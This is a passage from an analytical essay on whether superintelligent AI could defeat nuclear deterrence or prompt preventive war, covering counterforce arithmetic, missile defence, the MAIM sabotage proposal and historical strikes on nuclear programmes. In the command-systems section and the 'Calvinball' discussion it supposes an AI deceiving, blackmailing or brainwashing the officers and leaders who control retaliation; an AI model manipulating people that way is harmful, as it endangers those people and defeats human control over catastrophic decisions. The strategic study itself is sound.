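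The attacker has sometimes had the advantage. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But the Navy could never track them well enough to attack with confidence, and the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

A simple calculation shows how good an attacker would need to be. Suppose it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, the number of new missile submarines that the United States plans to build. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all of them is

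0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 12 missile submarines, there is a 46% chance that at least one survives. An American missile submarine typically carries about 90 warheads. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 12, the attacker would need a 99.92% chance against each.

### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and radio signals than their analysts can study. AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find a truck in this data, and it can be trained on pictures of the launchers that states parade in public.

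The attacker has to hit a mobile launcher as well as find it. If the launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it. That is an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would make the real area smaller. Pimpale notes that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, which would shrink the area to about 310 square kilometres. But doubling the launcher's speed would make either area four times as large. An attacker that could follow every launcher continuously and redirect missiles in flight would avoid this problem.

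The defender's other countermeasures are mostly cheap. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, or move under cloud cover and at night. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites. Winter-Levy stresses that a state can do all this without AI as good as the attacker's.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that counterforce, which means attacking a rival's nuclear weapons instead of its cities, was already becoming easier without superhuman AI. Silos are easy to find, so their safety depends on thick concrete, and Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy was making this protection much weaker. They calculated that one American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance by 2017. Two warheads would have a 96% chance if their errors were independent, but firing two at each of 100 silos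 would still leave four intact on average. Lieber and Press also argued that better sensors were making other weapons harder to hide.

Accuracy could also make an attack more politically acceptable. A precise missile can destroy a silo with a smaller warhead that produces little fallout. Pimpale, relying on Lieber and Press, thinks a future counterforce strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and that leaders might accept that toll.

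States have adapted their nuclear forces. In 2006, when Lieber and Press first warned that the United States might soon be able to disarm its rivals, China had about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland. In the early 2020s, China built more than 300 new missile silos.

### Shooting missiles down

An attacker that could intercept the surviving warheads would not need to destroy every weapon on the ground. AI could speed up tracking, help tell real warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors. Interception is very difficult because the warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and the defence has less than half an hour. The United States' current system against long-range missiles has hit its target in little more than half its tests.

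Suppose a much better defence could intercept each of 200 warheads with a 99% chance, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, two would get through, which could destroy two cities. A cyber strike with the same independent odds against each of 200 targets would also have about a 13% chance of hitting them all.

Missile defence is more useful when combined with a first strike. Suppose the earlier attacker, with a 95% chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, also has this defence, and each surviving submarine fires 90 warheads. The chance that no warhead arrives rises from 54% to about 70%. That is a big improvement, but few leaders would accept a roughly 30% chance of losing at least one city unless they thought the alternative was worse.

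Pimpale's case for missile defence depends on the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to counter each extra weapon the other adds. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence loses until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. A state that had become much richer could still win at that price by outspending its rival.

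Pimpale's evidence on costs also supports a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending, so even if AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by only a factor of two to three. He replies that components would get cheaper too. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

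The side firing the missiles can also counter defences. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and some newer missiles change course unpredictably. If no missile could get through, a state might deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. A defence that stopped every missile could therefore lead states to adopt weapons that are harder to monitor and more likely to be lost.

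### Command systems and the people in them

A state can't retaliate if its leaders don't know about the attack or can't send an order. The United States uses more than 150 systems to detect attacks and send orders, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. AI might find ways into their software. This is probably the most plausible way for it to undermine deterrence, given how quickly AI has improved at breaking into simulated company networks. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over warning systems outright, but thinks it could confuse or delay them.

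A delay would help the attacker mainly if it used the time to destroy the weapons. Fearon observes that any loss of communications is likely to be temporary, so the attacker would also need missiles or some way of overthrowing the government. States can disconnect important systems from outside networks, send messages by several methods and give crews printed codes. Breaking in early enough to prepare the attack would also risk discovery, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear war.

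Some states have arranged to retaliate even if their government no longer exists. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead.

AI might also deceive, blackmail or persuade the people who would order retaliation or carry it out. Nuclear forces normally require at least two people to agree before a weapon can be launched, and the attacker would have to reach many of them without anyone reporting it. Leaders are a weaker point, because an American president can order a launch alone and might wait too long if wrongly convinced that a warning was false. Perimeter and the British letters would not help at that moment, because the leader would still be alive. But surviving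 submarines could retaliate days later, once it was clear that the attack had been real.

### One flaw in many weapons

The calculations for submarines and warheads both assume that failures are independent, but real weapons often share weaknesses. If 12 submarines have the same design, a sensor that can find one might find all of them.

Suppose the attacker's method has a 95% chance of working against all 12 submarines and a 5% chance of working against none. The chance of destroying all 12 is then 95%, compared with 54% if the failures were independent, although the average number destroyed is 11.4 in both cases. The attacker also has a 5% chance of destroying none, which would be practically impossible with independent failures.

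The strongest argument that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence is that it might find a flaw shared by many weapons. A superintelligence would not need to hunt each weapon separately if it found a flaw in guidance software that every missile used, or in a component that one supplier had sold to every base. Weapons of the same type usually run the same software, and AI is already good at finding mistakes in software.

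States can protect themselves by not making all their nuclear weapons depend on the same systems. A flaw in a missile's software would not disable a bomber. Old equipment can also be hard to attack remotely, and the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear communication systems until 2019. Britain is more exposed because it has four missile submarines of one class, carrying one type of missile, and often only one is on patrol. Any state that updates all its nuclear forces with common software may lose some of the protection that older, more varied systems gave it by accident.

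### Fearon's case that deterrence will last

Fearon uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He thinks AI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by providing a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he argues that several limits would apply at any level of intelligence.

The laws of physics are the firmest limit on a superintelligence. It could not move a missile or a signal faster than light, and it would have to act through sensors, missiles and machines that sometimes break. Randomness is a second limit, as in Weisiger's example of a defender who tosses a coin. The toss is predictable in principle because it obeys physical laws, but the AI would not have the detailed measurements needed to predict it.

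Complexity limits prediction in a similar way. Small events can have large effects, and the number of interactions grows enormously as one looks further ahead. Fearon doubts that AI could predict whether two countries will be at war in a given year, for much the same reason that it couldn't predict next week's lottery numbers.

His last limit is that any new weapon, however brilliant its design, requires production and reorganisation. This applies less to a state whose machines do most of the work, but that state would first have to build the machines.

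Fearon then applies these limits to a disarming strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and silos almost simultaneously, and thousands of steps would have to go as planned. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack. A simulation could help, but some of its assumptions about the enemy might be wrong, and it would be hard to find out which. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate its own chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

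The defender has an easier task than the attacker, since only a few of its weapons need to survive and it can add decoys or hiding places until the attacker is unsure of destroying enough of them. Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first doesn't justify panic or very dangerous policies. He worries more about AGI helping terrorists make biological weapons and helping propagandists destroy trust.

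His point about testing applies better to some steps than to others. A navy can practise following a rival's submarines for years and check its results when they return to port. But it can't practise sinking them all within minutes while other forces attack the silos, and a plan could easily fail at that stage.

Fearon also assumes that the defender will respond in time. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. A large missile shield or thousands of new satellites would be easy to see, and rivals would have years to react. They might hardly notice if a state got better at analyzing images it already collects. Lalwani says a very fast takeoff could change the calculation, although both Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect institutions to slow the military use of AI.

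### Geist on hiding and deception

Fearon draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, to argue that some of the problems in a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. The main difficulty is sensor fusion, or deciding which signals from different instruments come from the same object. If three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match their signals. False signals and decoys make the problem harder.

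Computers often find good answers to such problems without checking every possibility, so a large number of possibilities does not by itself prove that an attacker would fail. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. But a good answer isn't enough for an attacker that wants to destroy every weapon, because it must know that none of the signals it dismissed as noise was a submarine.

Geist also thinks AI will help the side that is hiding. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) reports that Geist considers total awareness unreachable because adversaries can exploit ambiguity, movement and complicated surroundings. Karadeniz calls Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines" one of the book's most inventive. AI could, for example, plan the movements of dummy launchers to look as real as possible to the AI searching for them. If both sides had equally good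 AI, this might leave the searcher no better off than before. The dummies would help less if the searcher's AI were far better, since it might recognise patterns in their movements that the weaker AI had missed.

### Can anyone list what a superintelligence could do?

Fearon's countermeasures all address methods that somebody has already thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Gorillas could not have planned for rifles, or for a court order to clear their forest. If the comparison is right, human experts' failure to find a way around deterrence is only weak evidence that none exists.

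Fearon anticipates this reply and calls it "Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules during play. He imagines an exchange in which someone answers each countermeasure by crediting the AI with a new power. If states disconnect their command systems, the AI brainwashes the operators, and if they smuggle in bombs, it detects all the smugglers. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control leaders' minds, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be among people's main problems by then.

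His main answer is that no useful policy follows from assuming AI's powers are unlimited. If AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, there would be infinitely many threats and no defence against them. The only rational response would be to destroy all research into such AI everywhere, immediately and by force. Racing to get the AI first would make little sense, because no system of accountability could make it safe to trust even one's own government with such powers.

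This is a good argument against policies that depend on imagining one particular miracle, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail. A government could reasonably give it a 10% chance of succeeding without knowing how, and that would be enough to justify precautions that don't depend on the method, such as keeping several very different kinds of weapon. The gorilla comparison also has a weakness, because humans, unlike gorillas, know enough physics to rule out some things with confidence, and nuclear weapons already exist and need only work once.

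According to a commentary from LawAI, if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race to build it will not rule the world; if AGI threatens deterrence, everybody is in danger whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate.

### Would destroying most of the weapons be enough?

An attacker might be able to destroy 90% of a rival's arsenal long before it could destroy all of it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects that even an attempt to use speculative AI-designed methods to disable every weapon could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Specialists disagree about how much partial success would matter.

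Many academics think superhuman AI would matter very little to nuclear deterrence if Russia or China could still destroy several American cities, because no plausible gain would be worth that loss. They also think that trying to threaten those countries' weapons would only make the countries more dangerous. The American government has long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that there is a real difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A president who expected to lose two might also be more willing to escalate a crisis, and a rival who knew this might back down.

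The answer depends on what risks leaders would accept and for what purpose, which no calculation can settle. A leader who was secure in power would probably not risk two cities to dominate a rival, but one who expected to be overthrown or conquered might. AI could therefore weaken deterrence without defeating it, and the effect would be greatest in the crises where both sides cared most about the outcome.

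### Fear of losing the deterrent

A state can become dangerous merely by believing that it might lose its second-strike capability. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Those beliefs could come from hype as easily as from intelligence reports. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims about AI and disarming strikes, especially from people in the AI industry.

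A worried state can build more warheads, disperse its launchers or drive them faster. Winter-Levy warns that these steps may preserve the deterrent but also make accidents more likely and, through the security dilemma, contribute to an arms race.

Other precautions leave less time to decide. A state that fears losing its silos may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. He was right, and the system had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. A state that expected a superhuman attack on its command systems might not leave an officer time to reach that conclusion.

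A state might also let lower-ranking commanders launch on their own authority, or let a machine decide. Rendall and colleagues think automated retaliation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation might strengthen a threat, since an enemy that doubts a human leader would retaliate could not expect a machine to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But a false alarm would be much worse if the machine would not hold back. Several nuclear-armed states say they will keep humans in control of launch decisions, but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have not agreed on what this means or how to enforce it.

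In a crisis, two states' fears of attack could reinforce each other. If one state thinks its rival may be able to destroy its nuclear weapons, it has a reason to launch them before that happens. The rival knows this and so has a reason to attack first, even if it would rather wait. Fearon thinks war is more likely to start this way than through a planned disarming strike. Fear could also lead a state to attack its rival's AI programme years before any such crisis.

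A leader in AI that could not find its rival's submarines would have trouble reassuring the rival of this, because the rival could not tell whether the leader had failed to find them or was keeping its success secret. If the leader could find some of them, explaining how would help the rival hide them better. Lalwani recommends that governments check their own nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI might exploit, keep channels of communication open and be careful about claiming that AI will give them a wonder weapon. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly urge the United States to prepare for rapidly changing AI-enabled threats whichever country is ahead. The leader might resist some of this advice, since a rival that overestimates the leader's AI may be easier to intimidate.

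## Would states attack to stop a rival from getting there first?

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless in a few years might decide to fight while it still has a chance. Realists call this preventive war. Its aim is to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even if the rival has done nothing wrong and doesn't intend to. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, the attacker thinks the enemy is about to strike.

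### Why a shift in power can cause a war

Wars are expensive, so it isn't obvious why states fight them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that there is normally a bargain both sides would prefer to fighting. If both know that one of them would probably win most of a disputed territory in a war, they could divide it that way without fighting and save the lives and money.

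Bargaining can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. It can also fail because a state that will be stronger tomorrow cannot bind itself today not to exploit that strength, which is called a commitment problem. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that when power shifts greatly and rapidly, this problem can cause war even if both sides know all the facts.

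Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war would settle who gets it in both years. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year but only a 0.1 chance next year. A war costs each side 0.1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3

The rising state can offer the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Next year it could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it won't concede more than 0.2. The most that peace can give the declining state is therefore

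1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2

and it attacks.

Both states would do better than they could expect to do from war if the declining state received 0.7 in each of the two years. The declining state would get a total of 1.4 instead of 1.3, and the rising state would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But the rising state would have no reason to hand over 0.7 in the second year, and under anarchy nobody could force it to.

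Small changes in the numbers are enough to prevent this war:

| | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can give | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| The declining state's cost of war is 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | No |
| The shift is only 50% likely | 1.3 | 1.5 | No |
| Its chance of winning falls only to 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | No |

In the third case, the declining state has a 50% chance of keeping its 0.7 chance of winning. If it does, the rising state would concede up to 0.8 next year. If the shift happens, the rising state would concede only 0.2. The average is 0.5, so peace is worth 1.5. With the other numbers unchanged, the declining state attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than about 83% likely and the war would cost it less than 0.2.

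Nuclear retaliation could do more damage than the whole dispute is worth, so 0.5 is a cautious figure for the damage from war. Superintelligence might shift power enough to cause a war, but war with a nuclear-armed rival would be very destructive. To attack, a state would also have to be unusually sure about a technology that nobody has built.

### Do declining states attack?

In 1914 German generals worried that Russia's new railways and larger army would make it unbeatable by about 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted to fight before then. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that this fear was the main cause of the First World War, and that major wars usually begin with a dominant state that expects a steep decline. Historians still dispute how much of Germany's decision came from fear and how much from ambition.

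Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, also holds that the period when a rising state catches up is dangerous. But Organski expected the rising state to start the war, because it wants to change the rules that the dominant state made.

Many declining states have not attacked. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the Soviet Union lost its empire without a major war. Britain's decline took decades, so there was never a year when it had to fight or accept ruin. A state facing an intelligence explosion might have to choose much faster, but it would also have less time to understand what was happening.

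### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

A state with a monopoly on AGI may be more likely to attack than a state without AGI, even though the state without it has more to fear. The state without AGI would have to act on a forecast, against a rival that may already be stronger. The state with the monopoly would have seen what its AGI could do, so it would have less doubt that it would lose something important when a rival caught up. It might also expect a high chance of winning with few losses. The American nuclear monopoly is a counterexample, because the United States let it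 end without attacking the Soviet Union.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables in the RAND analysis:

- the size, speed and other characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well the available methods of prevention would work
- how much they would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or at least extreme demands from it, is inevitable anyway

The two-year example leaves out the last variable and assumes that the rising state will take whatever it can. A government that expected a stronger rival to leave it alone might accept decline. Canada, for instance, does not prepare for war when the American economy grows.

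On this analysis, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, with a lasting benefit to whoever develops it first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in explaining to governments how powerful AI could become. Doing so might make them more willing to fight over it, but few people would defend keeping them ignorant.

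RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and date are unclear. The example includes only the discouraging effect, but a frightened leader who can't estimate the probability of disaster may assume the worst.

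Rendall and colleagues expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a similar gamble would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

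### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state unwilling to start a war might still disable a rival's computers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Under its proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power knows that rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, so none of them makes the attempt.

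The sabotage would escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, and then to missile strikes on data centres or power plants. The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM works by disabling a threatening project in advance, not by retaliating after an attack, so the victim doesn't need to know who carried out the sabotage.

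The proposal can work only if rivals are able to see dangerous projects and disable them in time without starting a general war. They also need a rough shared idea of what would provoke an attack. The proposal therefore asks states to discuss red lines, allow inspections of data centres and build those centres far from cities. It also asks them not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

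Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He divides the prediction into three steps, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. He estimates a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that its sabotage delays the American effort by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a prediction can be fairly unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

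Sabotage can be worthwhile even when war is not. Suppose, to simplify the earlier example, that each state's share of next year's prize equals its chance of winning a war. The declining state then loses 0.6 from the shift. If sabotage would cause it a loss of 0.1, it needs a better than one-in-six chance of preventing the shift. If it expects retaliation to raise that loss to 0.5, it needs a better than five-in-six chance. The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on keeping the sabotage limited.

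### Can rivals see it coming?

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), thinks neither the United States nor China could watch the other's AI closely enough, because a new algorithm could matter as much as the chips and data centres that outsiders can count. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, partly because the company had needed much less computing power than they expected. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

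Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report, and that laboratories at many sites might contribute to it. Spying is itself dangerous, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it. A state might publish false information to look further behind than it is.

Because of these problems, a state might miss a real bid for superintelligence, or it might see China buying large numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for such a bid, and attack. False alarms could be common even if analysts are usually right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids, and analysts judge each project correctly 90% of the time. They will flag 45 of the real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two thirds of their alarms will be false.

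An alarm like this gives far less than the 83% confidence needed for war in the two-year example. But sabotage that costs 0.1 would be worthwhile if it worked a little more than half the time. A rational state might therefore sabotage many harmless projects, whose owners would want revenge.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would reduce the danger. They are partly right, since governments don't need a doctrine to fear each other. But inspections would take time to negotiate, and in the meantime a doctrine that treated sabotage as legitimate could encourage states to act on weak evidence.

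### Where is the red line?

AI capability usually improves by degrees, so a cautious state has no obvious moment to act, whereas a nuclear explosion is hard to confuse with anything else. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line first among the things that make nuclear deterrence effective. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also treats a clearly communicated red line, backed by a credible threat, as a condition of successful deterrence. Delaney describes how the leading state could use salami tactics, enlarging its data centres and training runs a little at a time so that no single step justified an attack.

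Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human involvement, which they would treat as grounds for disruption. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, the United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

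David Abecassis of MIRI thinks fully automated research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would be safer but harder to defend, because more ordinary research would cross it. Companies already use AI for much of their AI engineering, and a rival couldn't easily tell from outside how many humans were still making decisions.

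### Dispersed computing

A project spread across many sites would be harder to stop than one in a single data centre. Delaney notes that the leader might train its models across several sites or move its computers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too big and produce too much heat to hide easily underground, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research.

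An attack that misses some of its targets would achieve more against data centres than against nuclear weapons. A couple of surviving submarines can still destroy dozens of cities. But if an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 20 equal data centres, two will survive on average, leaving a tenth of the original computing capacity. That would slow research badly, and new data centres take years to build. However, the model itself could survive as a copy on a few disks, so the victim could resume from where it stopped. If the AI were already good enough to make weapons, even a tenth of the computers might be plenty.

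Experts disagree about whether AI projects should be protected from attack. MAIM's supporters want projects to stay vulnerable, because invulnerable projects can't be deterred. The RAND report that Clark discusses recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, because an attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends replacing threats of preventive war with restraint, assurance and resilience.

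RAND's advice would probably make war less likely if both sides were already well protected. But when a state starts hardening its data centres, its rival can see that sabotage will soon stop working, and so has a reason to act now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable.

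### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that stopping an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as having it destroyed, since the state loses the programme either way. It might as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still be useful, because a state might choose a less alarming research method or spend money on defence that it would otherwise have spent on racing. This is more modest than claiming that sabotage would keep everyone from seeking superintelligence.

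The threatened state might also retaliate. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja say the aggressor is the state trying to dominate everybody else and its rivals are defending themselves. Each government could believe it was the defender, which would make it harder for either to back down.

Delaney expects a saboteur to begin with cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other, and to launch missile strikes only if those failed. The steps he lists also include covert damage to cables and power connections, the assassination of researchers and, at the most extreme, nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. The early steps give both sides time to negotiate, but they also give the leading state time to hide its work, and after several attacks it might be angrier and less willing to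 compromise.

Conventional attacks on a nuclear power do not always lead to nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed long-range bombers at bases deep inside Russia, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But the two countries had been at war for years, and Ukraine was not threatening to end Russia's status as a great power.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models. China has little reason to risk a war if it can stay only a few months behind the United States, because the American lead may never become decisive. A promise by the United States not to exploit its lead might also make war less likely, though it would face the same commitment problem.

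### Strikes on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents for a strike on an AI programme are the attacks that governments have considered or made on nuclear programmes. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help prevent China from getting the bomb, or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested. American officials went on studying air strikes and sabotage, but in September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb the next month.

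One argument against a strike was that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power very much. American intelligence was also incomplete. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium from a plant whose progress they had underestimated. Fears about China's intentions also proved exaggerated. Less than eight years after the test, President Nixon visited Beijing to seek better relations.

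On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had only been drifting towards a nuclear weapon, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a serious, secret programme. Foreign intelligence agencies did not discover much of it until after the 1991 Gulf War. A missile strike could likewise convince a half-interested government that superintelligence was worth pursuing seriously and in secret.

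Israel and the United States used many means against Iran's nuclear programme, including malicious software, killings of scientists and sanctions. A 2015 agreement limited the programme, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and American aircraft then dropped very large bombs on two of them, including Fordow, which is inside a mountain. Afterwards, international inspectors could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

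In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption of Iran. The comparison became less reassuring on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and the fighting lasted more than five weeks before a ceasefire in April. Iranian drones also damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so attacking commercial data centres in wartime is no longer hypothetical.

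The Iranian case gives some support to the idea of an escalation ladder, because the two sides spent more than a decade on its lower steps. But it also shows that limited attacks can fail to resolve the dispute and lead to war.

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies bombed them. In 1969, the Soviet Union considered attacking the nuclear facilities of China, which already had a small arsenal, but decided against it. These precedents suggest that the United States and China would be very reluctant to bomb each other's data centres. They might be less reluctant to attack data centres in a country that couldn't retaliate.

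AI programmes also differ from nuclear ones in ways that matter to an attacker. A reactor has few civilian uses and sits in one place, whereas an AI data centre may also run hospitals' software and banks' payments, so destroying it would hurt many people who had nothing to do with the race. AI companies also sell their products to the public, so their work may look harmless to everyone except the rival government.

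### Taiwan

A state could slow its rival's AI by cutting off the rival's supply of chips, without attacking its territory. The obvious place to do this is Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war.

People sometimes argue that the chip industry protects Taiwan, because both China and the United States would suffer if the factories stopped. American export controls weaken this protection. If China already can't buy the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less when nobody else can buy them either, and a blockade might even reduce the American lead. China would still suffer badly, since its factories and trade depend on many other Taiwanese chips, and the United States might fight.

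A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would slow American AI without stopping it. Suppose the United States doubles its computing capacity every year and gets three quarters of its new chips from Taiwan. If that supply stopped for a year, its capacity would grow by 25% instead of 100%. But the chips it already had would keep working, and its researchers could still improve the software. A blockade would therefore be a poor response to an intelligence explosion already under way. It would be more useful years earlier, but China would then have less evidence that it needed one.

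China would probably not gain a working chip industry by capturing Taiwan's factories. They depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers, and fighting could easily ruin them.

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan, and the Taiwanese company TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. Once enough production has moved, China will have less to gain from a blockade. This creates another commitment problem during the transition, because a Chinese government that feared American superintelligence would have a reason to act before it lost its best means of slowing American AI development. But it might also expect the United States to care less about defending Taiwan later, which would be a reason to wait.

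A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a declaration of independence or a collision at sea. Delaney observes that once fighting had begun, further attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. A Chinese government that would never have started a war over data centres might then target them.

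## Would other states resist, follow or submit to the leader?

If one state pulled well ahead in AI and nobody attacked it, the others could resist, usually by balancing against it. They could also align with the stronger or more threatening side, which realists call bandwagoning. Italy did this in June 1940, when it joined the war on Germany's side as France was collapsing. If the leader were strong enough, the others might have to obey it.

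### Why realists expect resistance

Most realists think states more often balance against a stronger power than join it. States generally want to stay independent, as the think tank Defense Priorities points out, and a state that joins the stronger side has to rely on that side's continued goodwill. If it joins the weaker side, its partners need it more and so have to treat it better.

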